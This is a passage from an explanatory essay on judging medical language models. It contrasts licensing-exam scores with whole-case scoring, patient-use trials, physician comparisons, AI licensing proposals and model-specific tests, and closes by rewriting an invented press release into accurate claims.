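A comparison that changes only the format is more informative. Gong and colleagues cite research in which models' diagnostic accuracy fell from 82% on written cases to 62.7% when the models had to gather the information through conversation. An exam score would not have predicted that drop, or the more favorable result, also mentioned in the review, that readers in blinded comparisons consistently rated models as more empathetic than physicians.

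The best evidence on ranking models comes from NOHARM, a benchmark built from 100 real consultations between primary care doctors and specialists. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* reports results for 31 models, whose recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases. The models' safety scores correlated only moderately with their scores on existing benchmarks of AI and medical knowledge. A hospital could therefore use exam scores to shortlist models, but they would be a poor way to pick the safer of two.

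A model's strengths across a hospital's work can also differ from a person's. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), by Suhana Bedi and her colleagues, tested nine models on 37 benchmarks covering clinical and office work. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models scored 0.74 to 0.85 for writing clinical notes but 0.53 to 0.63 for administration. They consistently struggled to assign billing codes and to calculate medical values from a patient's notes. Someone who pictured the model as a doctor would probably expect paperwork to be the easiest work. The benchmarks use different scoring methods, so comparisons between categories are only rough.

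### Scoring whole cases

An exam gives a mark for each question, but a patient needs the whole sequence of decisions to be right. If a model has a 90% chance of getting each of five steps right, and the steps are independent, its chance of getting all five right is

0.9⁵ = 0.59

By the same calculation, models with almost equal exam scores can differ much more on cases that take several steps. A model that gets 95% of steps right would complete 77% of five-step cases without a mistake, while one that gets 99% right would complete 95%.

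The 59% figure rests on the strong assumption that errors at the five steps are independent. If all the errors fell in the same patients, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time would get 90% of whole cases right. If no patient had more than one error, it would get 50% right. In real work, a wrong diagnosis can also lead to the wrong treatment, but a test result may reveal the mistake in time. If someone catches half of the errors before they matter, the 59% rises to 0.95⁵ = 77%.

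Cha, Zhao and Zong (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance on Multistep Clinical Cases*, tested models on 189 cases from the Chinese medical licensing exam, each with two to four questions. A model got credit for a case only if it answered every question correctly. The researchers also calculated how many cases each model would get right if its errors were independent.

| Model | Questions right | Whole cases right | Whole cases expected if errors are independent |
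|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.9% | 79.9% | 76.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.6% | 76.2% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.8% | 71.4% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4o | 83.5% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

The last two columns are so close that multiplication explains nearly all of the drop from questions to cases, though Cha and colleagues present it as a limitation of current models. The models did not get worse as a case went on. They couldn't have, because the researchers asked every question in a separate conversation, so earlier mistakes could not affect later answers. The study therefore doesn't measure how well a model follows a patient from diagnosis to treatment.

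The same multiplication applies to people. A candidate who just reached the exam's 60% pass mark, and whose errors were independent, would pass despite getting every question right in only about 29% of these cases. Comparing a model's whole-case score with a person's score on single questions would therefore underrate the model. Whole-case scoring is still useful because it is closer to what a patient experiences, but people's scores have to be calculated the same way.

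### The model alone and the model in patients' hands

In the hospital's plan, a patient types the question. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested what difference this makes. (Andrew Bean also led the review of 445 benchmarks.) They gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of everyday medical situations and asked which service each one called for, from self-care to an ambulance, and which conditions might be responsible. There were ten situations, and three doctors had agreed on the right service for each. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website.

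When the researchers gave the models the full description, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. Participants who used the models named one less than 34.5% of the time. Transcripts of the conversations show where correct suggestions failed to make it into the participants' answers.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
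| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The first loss happened partly because participants left things out. In 16 of 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information, and a doctor would have asked for the rest. The models also made mistakes. When two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

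The second loss happened because participants couldn't tell good suggestions from bad ones. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of those were correct. Two participants seem to have chosen among them using cues they would use to judge a person, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high in the control group as among participants who used models. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right service, and each got it right less than half the time. The models alone chose the right service only 56.3% of the time, so even a perfect conversation would have left many people with the wrong advice about where to go.

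Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. They scored the models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions. The scores were largely unrelated to how participants did, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while participants using it scored below 20%. They also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and their results for each situation did not predict which ones real people would find difficult. These comparisons are rough because there were only ten situations, but the gaps between the participants' results and the other scores are too large to be due to chance.

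The study may be too pessimistic about a current product. Its data are from autumn 2024, and newer models may ask more questions before they answer, as ChatGPT Health did when OpenAI repeated the emergency study. The participants were also paid £2.25 to act out someone else's symptoms. A person with a real headache can notice new details when asked about it, though they may also be frightened. Any hospital that plans to give patients a model to use should run a small version of this experiment with that model, and include a group that uses what patients use now.

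Clinicians, too, sometimes score lower with a model's help than the model scores alone. In a 2024 trial listed in *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, physicians scored 74% on written diagnostic cases without GPT-4 and 76% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. But in a trial about managing treatment, physicians' scores rose from 35.7% to 43.0% with GPT-4, almost matching the 43.7% it scored alone. How much of a model's ability carries over to patient care seems to depend on the task as well as the user.

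### Studies in which models match or beat physicians

There is also much evidence that models can do well outside multiple-choice exams. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* lists eight comparisons with physicians from 2024 to 2026, and the model did better in all eight.

| Cases | Model | Physicians compared | Physicians | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 written diagnostic cases | GPT-4 | 50 in internal, emergency and primary care medicine | 74% | 92% |
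| 5 written cases about managing treatment | GPT-4 | 92 in the same fields | 35.7% | 43.7% |
| 302 difficult published cases | PaLM 2, adapted | 20 in internal medicine | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| 159 text consultations with actors | PaLM 2, adapted | 20 in primary care | 66% | 78% |
| Text consultations with actors, including skin photographs and heart tracings | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 19 in primary care | 68% | 80% |
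| 100 series of visits with actors | Gemini 1.5 Flash, adapted | 21 in primary care | 72% | 95% |
| 311 simulated emergency visits based on hospital records | GPT-4o and o1-preview | 10 in internal medicine, radiology and blood cancer care | 78.1% | 87.8% |
| 76 real emergency patients, on arrival | o1 | 2 senior physicians | 55.3% and 50.0% | 67.1% |

The percentages measure different things, such as how often the first diagnosis was right or how often any of the first ten was, so they can be compared only within a row.

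In most of the cases, somebody had already decided which facts about the patient mattered and written them down in order, which is a large part of a doctor's work. In the studies with actors, the model had to ask questions, but the physicians had to type in a chat window, which few of them were used to. That probably made them look worse than they would in a consulting room. Most of the physicians were generalists, so these studies don't show that a model beats a specialist in the specialist's field.

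The study in the last row is the hardest to dismiss. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) used the records of randomly selected patients from a Boston hospital's emergency department, without cleaning them up. The model and two senior physicians each listed possible diagnoses at three points. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing who or what had written each one, and mostly said they couldn't tell.

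When the patients first arrived, o1 gave the exact or a very close diagnosis in 51 of the 76 cases, compared with 42 and 38 for the two physicians. By the time of admission to a ward or intensive care, when much more information was available, o1 did so in 62 cases and the physicians in 60 and 53. The model's advantage was largest when the least information was available, which is the opposite of what one would expect if models could do well only on questions that supply all the facts.

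The same paper includes five other experiments, with mixed but mostly strong results. On the five treatment cases, o1-preview scored a median of 89%, compared with 34% for physicians. On six unpublished diagnostic cases, which it is unlikely to have memorised, it scored 97% and physicians scored 74%, but with so few cases the difference just missed statistical significance. The model was not significantly better than physicians at listing dangerous diagnoses that a doctor must not miss, and this skill may matter more to a hospital than the average score.

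In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey praised the paper but objected to its press release for saying the model had outperformed doctors in emergency room "decisions". The model gave second opinions from text, but it didn't decide whom to treat first, examine patients or manage their care. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield pointed out that nobody had analysed which patients the model got wrong. If its errors were concentrated among elderly patients, for example, the model could be unreliable for them despite a good average score.

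The preprint *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) claimed "superhuman" performance in every experiment. The journal version was worded more cautiously, without "superhuman" in its title or abstract, although the results had hardly changed.

The newest models tested in the eight comparisons were o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are both several generations old. Current models would probably do better on the same cases. Improvement with real patients is less certain, because the difficulties there come partly from the patients and the setting.

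*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested Google's AMIE, a model adapted for medical conversations, at an academic primary care practice. AMIE took histories from patients with urgent problems and discussed possible diagnoses with them. The overall quality of its diagnoses and plans was similar to that of the clinic's doctors, although it had only the text chat and couldn't see the patients' records. Patients and clinicians responded well to it. This is much better evidence of performance on the job than any exam score, but the study was designed to test whether such a system could work safely in a clinic, and it can't show whether patients ended up healthier.

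These results are consistent with the experiment with the British public, because nurses and doctors had already collected and recorded the information in the emergency study, while untrained people had to decide what to mention in the public one. AMIE's designers built it to ask for the information it needs, and it did well with real patients. The physician comparisons are more encouraging for a hospital whose pharmacists will use a model alongside the patient's record than for one that plans to give patients a general chatbot.

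### Proposals to license clinical AI

Even good evidence about performance doesn't settle Kane's last step, the decision. Doctors get legal permission to practise through a licence based on evidence, and some people now want to license AI systems in the same way.

The most ambitious proposal is the AI Clinical Services Act, a model bill for American states from the Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes version 2.1, which the institute posted in September 2026. A state would license companies to provide care through AI, including systems that diagnose and prescribe without a person supervising each case. A company would first get a two-year provisional licence, then a full one if its system did at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider".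 If the state didn't decide on an application within 90 days, the company would automatically get the provisional licence based on its own sworn statement.

Legislators in Idaho and Iowa introduced earlier versions in 2026, and neither passed. Nonalgorithmic expects more states to consider such bills in 2027.

The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, opposes treating an AI system as a practitioner, a position that one of its press releases put as "don't call it doctor". Under its October 2026 framework, AI should earn clinical authority through evidence and keep it through demonstrated performance. A footnote defines the framework's term "licensure" as permission for a system to work "in a defined clinical capacity", as distinct from a licence to practise medicine. In November the AMA adopted a policy that AI can't hold a physician's licence, as its *Who can be licensed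 as a physician?* explains.

Both sides have money at stake. The Cicero bill contains a warning against protecting the economic interests of the traditional professions, which is a fair criticism of a doctors' association that wants to decide who counts as a doctor. But the bill would also cap some damages against companies in the state's trial programme, which, as Nonalgorithmic notes, serves the economic interests of AI companies.

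The AMA's approach of approving one function at a time fits the evidence better. Performance varies so much from task to task that a good result in diagnosis is weak evidence of skill at assigning billing codes or talking to patients. A doctor's licence can be broad because the doctor has done years of supervised work across many tasks, and no AI system has an equivalent record.

States have allowed much narrower uses. Utah is testing a system from the company Doctronic that helps renew existing prescriptions. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that a licensed practitioner still authorises every request, and that the state's medical licensing board recommended in April that Utah suspend the programme pending further discussion. In October Utah also approved a one-year programme in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. The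 headline of TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026) says this happens without direct human oversight, but WBAP's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reports that doctors must still review every case. Both could be true if doctors review each case after the system issues the prescription.

Other states regulate how AI systems are described. Reason reports that Nevada bans AI systems from producing any statement that implies they can provide professional mental health care. Tanner reports that legislators across the country introduced more than 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of 2026, and that 33 had become law by the end of July.

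Caution can also harm patients. Utah started the renewal programme because some patients struggle to see anyone who can renew their medication. Without an AI system, they may run out of pills, so a system somewhat worse than a doctor could still leave them better off.

### False certification and liability

Critics of exam scores can argue that a pass falsely suggests a model is qualified to practise medicine. People outside medicine rarely see the other conditions a doctor has to meet for a licence. They learn to treat "passed the licensing exam" as shorthand for "fit to practise", and may do the same for a model that has met none of those conditions.

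The argument depends on whether anyone relies on models passing exams. Nobody has shown that exam results lead hospitals to buy models or regulators to approve them, and the Cicero bill's standard is performance compared with that of a prudent provider. A company could easily meet that standard if performance were measured by an exam, since the best models now outscore nearly every candidate, but it would be much harder to meet if performance were measured by patients' health. Nonalgorithmic proposes that the evidence for a licence should be an independent measurement, on patients like those who will use the service, with published results. An exam score meets at most the last of these conditions.

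The second complaint is that calling a model a doctor makes it unclear who is responsible for its mistakes. A medical board can question or discipline a doctor over a decision, but it can't do either to a model. Under the Cicero bill, a company holds the licence and can pay a fine or lose it. The physician the company names as medical director would not automatically be liable for what the system does.

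Licensing could also make responsibility clearer. The bill states that a provider–patient relationship exists when a patient relies on the service, so an injured patient would at least know which company owed them a duty of care. At present, a patient harmed by a chatbot's advice may have to work out whether the developer, the hospital or a doctor who glanced at the answer is to blame. Exemptions and caps that leave the named provider with only part of the cost blur responsibility more than the licence does.

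The AMA published its own proposal at the end of October 2026, which would divide responsibility according to each party's authority, access to information and ability to prevent the harm. Suppose the hospital's model recommends a normal dose to a patient who needs a lower one because of kidney disease. If the model had the patient's record and failed to account for the diagnosis, the developer would bear much of the responsibility. The hospital would bear much of it if it had given the model to patients without connecting it to their records or checking that it asked about kidney disease. A pharmacist who reviewed the answer with the record open would share the blame, but one who had ten seconds per answer and no record would have had little chance to prevent the harm.

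The exam score doesn't help assign responsibility in any of these versions. The hospital would need to show what it had tested before letting patients use the model, and "it passed the licensing exam" would be a weak defence if nobody had checked whether the model's replies included a question about kidneys.

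## Choosing a test and reporting its result

A hospital that wants to show what it tested before letting patients use a model has to choose tests that fit that decision. It can give the model a human exam, an altered version of the exam, or a test that researchers built around the ways models fail, or it can try the model on the real job with real users. Most hospitals will need more than one kind of test.

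| Test | When it fits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Human exam, unchanged | Narrowing down a long list of models, or a use close to the exam itself, such as explaining past papers | How the model does with patients |
| Altered exam | Checking a particular suspicion, such as reliance on familiar wording | How often the weakness matters in practice |
| Real task with real users | Deciding whether patients or staff should use the model | Whether the next version will do as well |
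| Test built for models | Looking for mistakes that an exam writer would have no reason to expect | How people would do, unless people take it too |

### From a cheap screen to a trial with users

Licensing exams can screen out weaker models but can't separate the best ones, which all score near the top. In *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models*, no configuration reached the 65% pass mark on a medical licensing exam. The paper contrasts this with a reported score of 87.7% on MedQA for the medical model MedGemma 27B. A hospital screening models should therefore give them all the same exam.

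An altered exam is useful when the hospital has a specific worry. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) introduces 100 USMLE-style questions in which the familiar answer is wrong. In one question, the patient takes a blood thinner, which usually makes a brain bleed a serious possibility, but this patient has no brain. Five physicians averaged 66%, and the four best models scored between 48% and 52%.

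The researchers wrote the questions to make models answer wrongly, so the gap doesn't mean that models reason worse than physicians about ordinary patients. The models also date from 2024. Some small medical models scored close to 0% because their replies went off topic. Guessing would have scored higher, so their results are a poor measure of how much medicine they knew.

Kim and colleagues also checked whether the 20 questions that most of the physicians got wrong were faulty. Over 15 runs, DeepSeek-R1 was consistently right on 45% of them and consistently wrong on 40%. The researchers argue that flawed questions would have produced wavering answers instead. That is fair for ambiguous questions, but a mistake in the answer key would make a good model look consistently wrong. Better evidence comes from their rereading of the eight questions that both the physicians and the model had missed,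 which turned up no systematic flaws.

Only a trial of the real task can justify giving a model to patients, but it is also the most expensive test, so it makes sense to run it on a short list of models. Deborah Raji, who wants researchers to build tests from clinical work, told Science News that her colleague Roxana Daneshjou recruits people to try to make a model fail. Raji also wants hospitals to publish which AI products they use and how staff use them. A hospital could then test a model on problems other hospitals had already run into.

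### Deriving a test from a model's training

Exam writers look for questions that separate strong candidates from weak ones. In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) instead started from what developers train a model to do, which is mostly to predict the next word of internet text. They reasoned that a model should do worse when a task is rare online or when the right answer is unlikely text. They expected unlikely wording in the question to matter too, but less often. They call this the teleological approach, from the Greek word for a goal.

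One test used shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!" Anyone who knows the method can decode any message by moving the letters back. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. The size of the shift mattered even more. GPT-4 did fairly well with a shift of 13, which people online often use to hide spoilers, but decoded less than 3% of messages correctly with a shift of 12.

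Bayes' rule explains why the likelihood of the answer should matter:

chance of an answer, given the cipher ∝ (how well the answer fits the cipher) × (how likely the answer is as text)

For a perfect decoder, only one answer fits, so how likely the sentence is makes no difference. A model estimates the fit imperfectly, which gives common sentences an advantage. GPT-4 decoded one message about people's names that "were chanted for security reasons" and returned "changed" instead of "chanted". If the model rated "chanted" as fitting the letters ten times as well, but "changed" as a hundred times more likely in that sentence, it would favor "changed" by ten to one.

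A hospital could look for the same weakness in dose calculations. At 10 mg per kilogram, a child of 25 kg needs 250 mg and a child of 23 kg needs 230 mg. The arithmetic is equally easy, but 250 mg probably appears far more often in medical text. If a model did worse on the less common doses, the hospital would know which answers a pharmacist should check. An exam probably wouldn't reveal this, because its writers have no reason to think 230 is harder than 250.

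McCoy and colleagues claim only that some tasks are harder for models than others, not that models can't do them. They accept that people also do better on familiar tasks, though they suspect the effect is smaller than in models, and they say a fair comparison would have to test people in the same way. To learn how human-like a model is, they recommend first finding out what affects its performance and then asking which of those things also affect people. Starting with a human test exaggerates the similarity, because there is usually one way to be right and many ways to be wrong, and a human test is designed to catch the mistakes people make.

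### Whether the effect survives in newer models

Later in 2024, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the GPT-4 tests on o1, which OpenAI had also trained to work through problems step by step. On the original tasks, o1 did about equally well on common and rare versions. But its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. The gap between common and rare versions returned when the researchers made the tasks harder, for example by asking o1 to sort words that all began with the same letter. Tests derived from how models are trained have to change when developers change that training.

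*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models from 2026 on 80 programming problems. The best models solved all of them in Python or JavaScript, but no model solved more than about 11% in any of five obscure languages. One of these, Brainfuck, has only eight commands. GPT-5.4 solved 2 of the 80 problems in Brainfuck on the first attempt, and 5 when it could see its errors and try again up to five times.

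Three months later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) reported tests in which models could save files and run code any number of times. GPT-5.4 solved 79 of the 80 Brainfuck problems, usually by writing a Python program that generated the Brainfuck code. When the researchers banned this, it solved 29. Someone who had read only the earlier result would have badly underestimated what GPT-5.4 could do with ordinary tools.

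The second study also shows that models with similar scores on a familiar test can differ widely on a less familiar one. GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 scored 78.2% and 76.8% on SWE-Bench Verified, a popular test of fixing real software, but averaged 99.7% and 11.3% on four of the obscure languages.

Low scores there had different causes. Sharma and colleagues gave three weaker models a small library of helper code that contained no solutions. On Brainfuck, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 12 problems to 64 and GPT-5.4 mini from 5 to 53, while Claude Haiku 4.5 rose only from 4 to 7. Written advice about the same strategy hardly helped. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini had evidently scored low mainly because they lacked the right tools, while Haiku still couldn't solve most of the problems with them.

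These studies are weaker evidence than the cipher studies that rarity itself causes the difficulty. The inventors of Brainfuck and similar languages made them awkward on purpose, while a shift of 12 is no harder in itself than a shift of 13. *A Multi-Language Object-Oriented Programming Benchmark for Large Language Models* (2025) also provides some evidence against rarity as the cause, since several models did better in some less common languages than in more common ones. But the differences were small, and one of the less common languages was PHP, which is still well known.

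In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), models averaged 96% on standard probability exercises and 59% on counterintuitive ones, although many of the counterintuitive ones needed only elementary methods. Such problems fool people too, so the lower score alone doesn't show a weakness specific to models.

### Medical tests built for models

In *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a medical test for one expected failure, sticking with a familiar diagnosis after the decisive evidence has changed. The test has 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. The first case in each pair is typical of its disease, and the second keeps most of the details but replaces the key findings so that a different diagnosis is correct. Four physicians reviewed 1,500 of the pairs and found 96.1% acceptable.

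The main measure is the trap rate:

trap rate = (altered cases in which the model repeats the old diagnosis) / (typical cases it got right)

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 typical cases right. On the altered versions of those 80, it gives the new diagnosis 48 times, the old one 24 times and some other diagnosis 8 times. Its ordinary accuracy is 80%, its trap rate is 24/80 = 30%, and it gets both cases right in 48% of pairs. An exam made up of typical cases would measure only the 80% accuracy. Chen and colleagues tested 17 models and systems built on them, and found that leading models had high ordinary accuracy but also severe trap rates.

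Researchers can also derive a test from the known limits of a model's architecture. *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (2026) sorted 313 questions about patient records by how many steps of reasoning each required. It did this before running any model, so the results couldn't influence the sorting. It also corrected a scoring fault from its pilot, which had counted partly correct answers as wrong and made the models look worse than they were.

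A test built for models needs evidence of validity as much as a borrowed exam does. Chen's team chose cases in which two diagnoses were almost equally likely, and such cases may be rare in a clinic. Before using the trap rate to choose a product, a hospital would want to know whether models with lower rates also misdiagnose fewer real patients.

### Whether to give up human tests

Sühr and colleagues, who call it an "ontological error" to read human traits into a model's score without further evidence, want researchers to stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop AI-specific ones. They accept that comparing models with people can be informative. They also list problems that researchers have to solve first:

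- Researchers have to decide whether a model counts as one test-taker or a whole population, and what a representative sample of models would be.
- Models change so quickly that a test calibrated on one generation may not suit the next.
- Nobody has settled which qualities to measure. Anxiety may mean nothing in a model, while some important differences between models may have no human counterpart.
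- Researchers have yet to make full use of experiments that are impossible with people, such as training every model on the same practice material so that none benefits from better preparation.

Sühr's team also warn against validating a new test by comparing it with old ones. They imagine a benchmark called "IntelliBench", whose makers say it measures general intelligence because models that do well on other benchmarks do well on it. But scores on all of these benchmarks might reflect only how large the models are and how much data they were trained on.

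Most of these problems matter more to someone designing one test for all models than to a hospital evaluating one product for one task. The hospital should still be wary of a vendor that offers a score for "clinical intelligence" on a new AI-specific test.

Ibrahim and Cheng think researchers rely too much on human tests but should combine them with other approaches rather than abandon them. Their suggestions include updating benchmarks regularly, testing models in conversation with users, and adding tests for weaknesses specific to models, such as those McCoy's team found.

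The medical tests above support combining comparisons to people with tests on models. Kim's team and Chen's team both took their central idea from human psychology. It was the Einstellung effect, the tendency to keep using a familiar solution when it no longer fits. Thinking of a model as a person gave them a hypothesis, which they then tested on models.

The best defence of human terms as shorthand is also that they help people make predictions. Saying that a model "believes" the patient has a brain bleed is a quick way to predict which treatment it will recommend next. On the Spanish entrance exams, the models' wrong answers were often the ones most popular with candidates, so picturing a candidate would have predicted many of them. But it would not have predicted that GPT-4 could decode text shifted by 13 letters but not by 12. Human terms are therefore reasonable for making a prediction,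 provided someone checks it. For reporting results, Freire and colleagues recommend describing specific capacities that a system has demonstrated. A hospital learns more from "calculates adult doses correctly" than from "understands medicine".

### What to report

A score, low or high, is hard to interpret without the conditions that produced it. A headline could be "GPT-5.4 can't write Brainfuck" or "GPT-5.4 writes Brainfuck almost perfectly", depending on whether the model could run code.

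| Report | Details to include |
|---|---|
| Model and version | The exact version, its settings, and any tools it could use, such as web search or running code |
| Date | The day of the test, since a company may change a product without changing its name |
| Prompt | The full text, and how many other prompts the testers tried |
| Number of runs | The average and the range, not just the best run |
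| Exposure to the questions | When the questions became public and when the model's training data end |
| Comparison group | Who the people were, how many took part, and whether they answered the same questions under the same conditions |
| What the testers left out | Questions they removed, and how they counted refusals and unreadable answers |
| Claim | One sentence on what the score supports, and for which use |

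*Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam* (2025) notes that GPT-5 has separate settings for how much it reasons and how long its explanation is, and that few models offer such fine control. These settings are easy to forget, but without them "GPT-5 scored 90%" could describe several rather different tests.

Kim's team followed most of this list. They gave a cut-off date for the models (19 December 2024), averaged 15 runs of each, and published their code and questions. They also stated the specialties of all five physicians (three in internal medicine, one in paediatrics and one in neurology), so readers can see that "physicians" here included no surgeons.

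Testers should also give a margin of error, even for a perfect score. Sharma's team ran three sessions for each model and language and calculated a 95% confidence interval for the main session. For a model that solved all 80 problems, the interval runs from 95.4% to 100%, so the model could still fail on up to about one in 22 similar problems.

### Rewriting a press release

Suppose a company publishes this announcement:

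> An AI doctor has passed a licensing exam with a score of 92%, beating human doctors, who average 70%. It understands even complex cases. Hospitals can now trust it to answer patients' questions.

The company and its figures are invented. Its records contain the following facts:

- On 3 March 2026 the company tested version 2.1 of its model on a 200-question exam from 2024. The model's training data run to the middle of 2025.
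- The testers left out 20 questions with pictures. They ran the other 180 five times with one prompt, and the model got between 155 and 166 right, with an average of 160.
- On the 40 questions that describe a long case, it averaged 34 right.
- Candidates need 60% to pass. Those who sat the exam were final-year medical students, who averaged 70% on all 200 questions and 72% on the 180.
- Nobody has tested the model on patients' questions.

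| Press release | What the data support |
|---|---|
| AI doctor passes licensing exam. | A language model scored above the pass mark on the text questions of a medical licensing exam. |
| The system scored 92%, | On 3 March 2026, version 2.1 answered an average of 160 of 180 questions correctly (89%) over five runs with one prompt. The runs ranged from 86% to 92%. The testers left out 20 questions with pictures. |
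| beating human doctors, who average 70%. | Final-year medical students averaged 72% on the same 180 questions. |
| It understands even complex cases. | It answered 34 of the 40 questions about long cases correctly (85%). The exam became public before the model's training data end, so the model may have seen the questions. |
| Hospitals can now trust it to answer patients' questions. | The company has not tested the model on patients' questions. The result is a good reason to do so. |

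Removing "doctor" stops readers from crediting the model with years of supervised work, and removing "passes" stops them from thinking that it took the whole exam. The new headline keeps the pass mark because the model clearly beat it. Even if it had got all 20 picture questions wrong, it would have scored 160 out of 200, or 80%. A headline that said only that the model "answered some exam questions" would mislead readers by understating the result.

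Giving the average prevents the company from presenting its luckiest run as typical. The luckiest run is only three points above the average here, but that could be enough to put the model ahead of a rival whose makers reported an average. The 180 questions are also a sample of what the examiners could have asked, and the 95% confidence interval for a score of 89% runs from about 83% to 93%.

The company had no data on doctors, so the new comparison is with the students, using their score on the same questions the model answered. Comparing the model's score without pictures to a human score with them would slightly exaggerate the model's lead.

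Readers who see the word "understands" may expect good judgement in any complicated case, even when the patient forgets to mention something. They can see from the number what the model did, including that it did a little worse on long cases than on the rest. They also learn from the note about exposure that its score might be lower on new questions. The company could check this by running the model on the next exam as soon as it is published.

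The last change prevents a hospital from treating an exam result as a measure of how well the model would do the job. It also avoids suggesting that the model would do badly with patients, since nobody knows whether it would.

The rewritten version is much longer. A newspaper with room for only one line could write "Model gets 89% on text questions from medical exam, not yet tested with patients."

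No evidence yet shows that neutral wording alone improves researchers' judgements. Testing the rewrite wouldn't isolate the effect of wording, because the rewrite also adds facts, which probably help more. Researchers can allow for the 20 missing questions only if they know about them, whether the headline says "passes" or something more neutral. An editor with time for only one change should add the missing facts.
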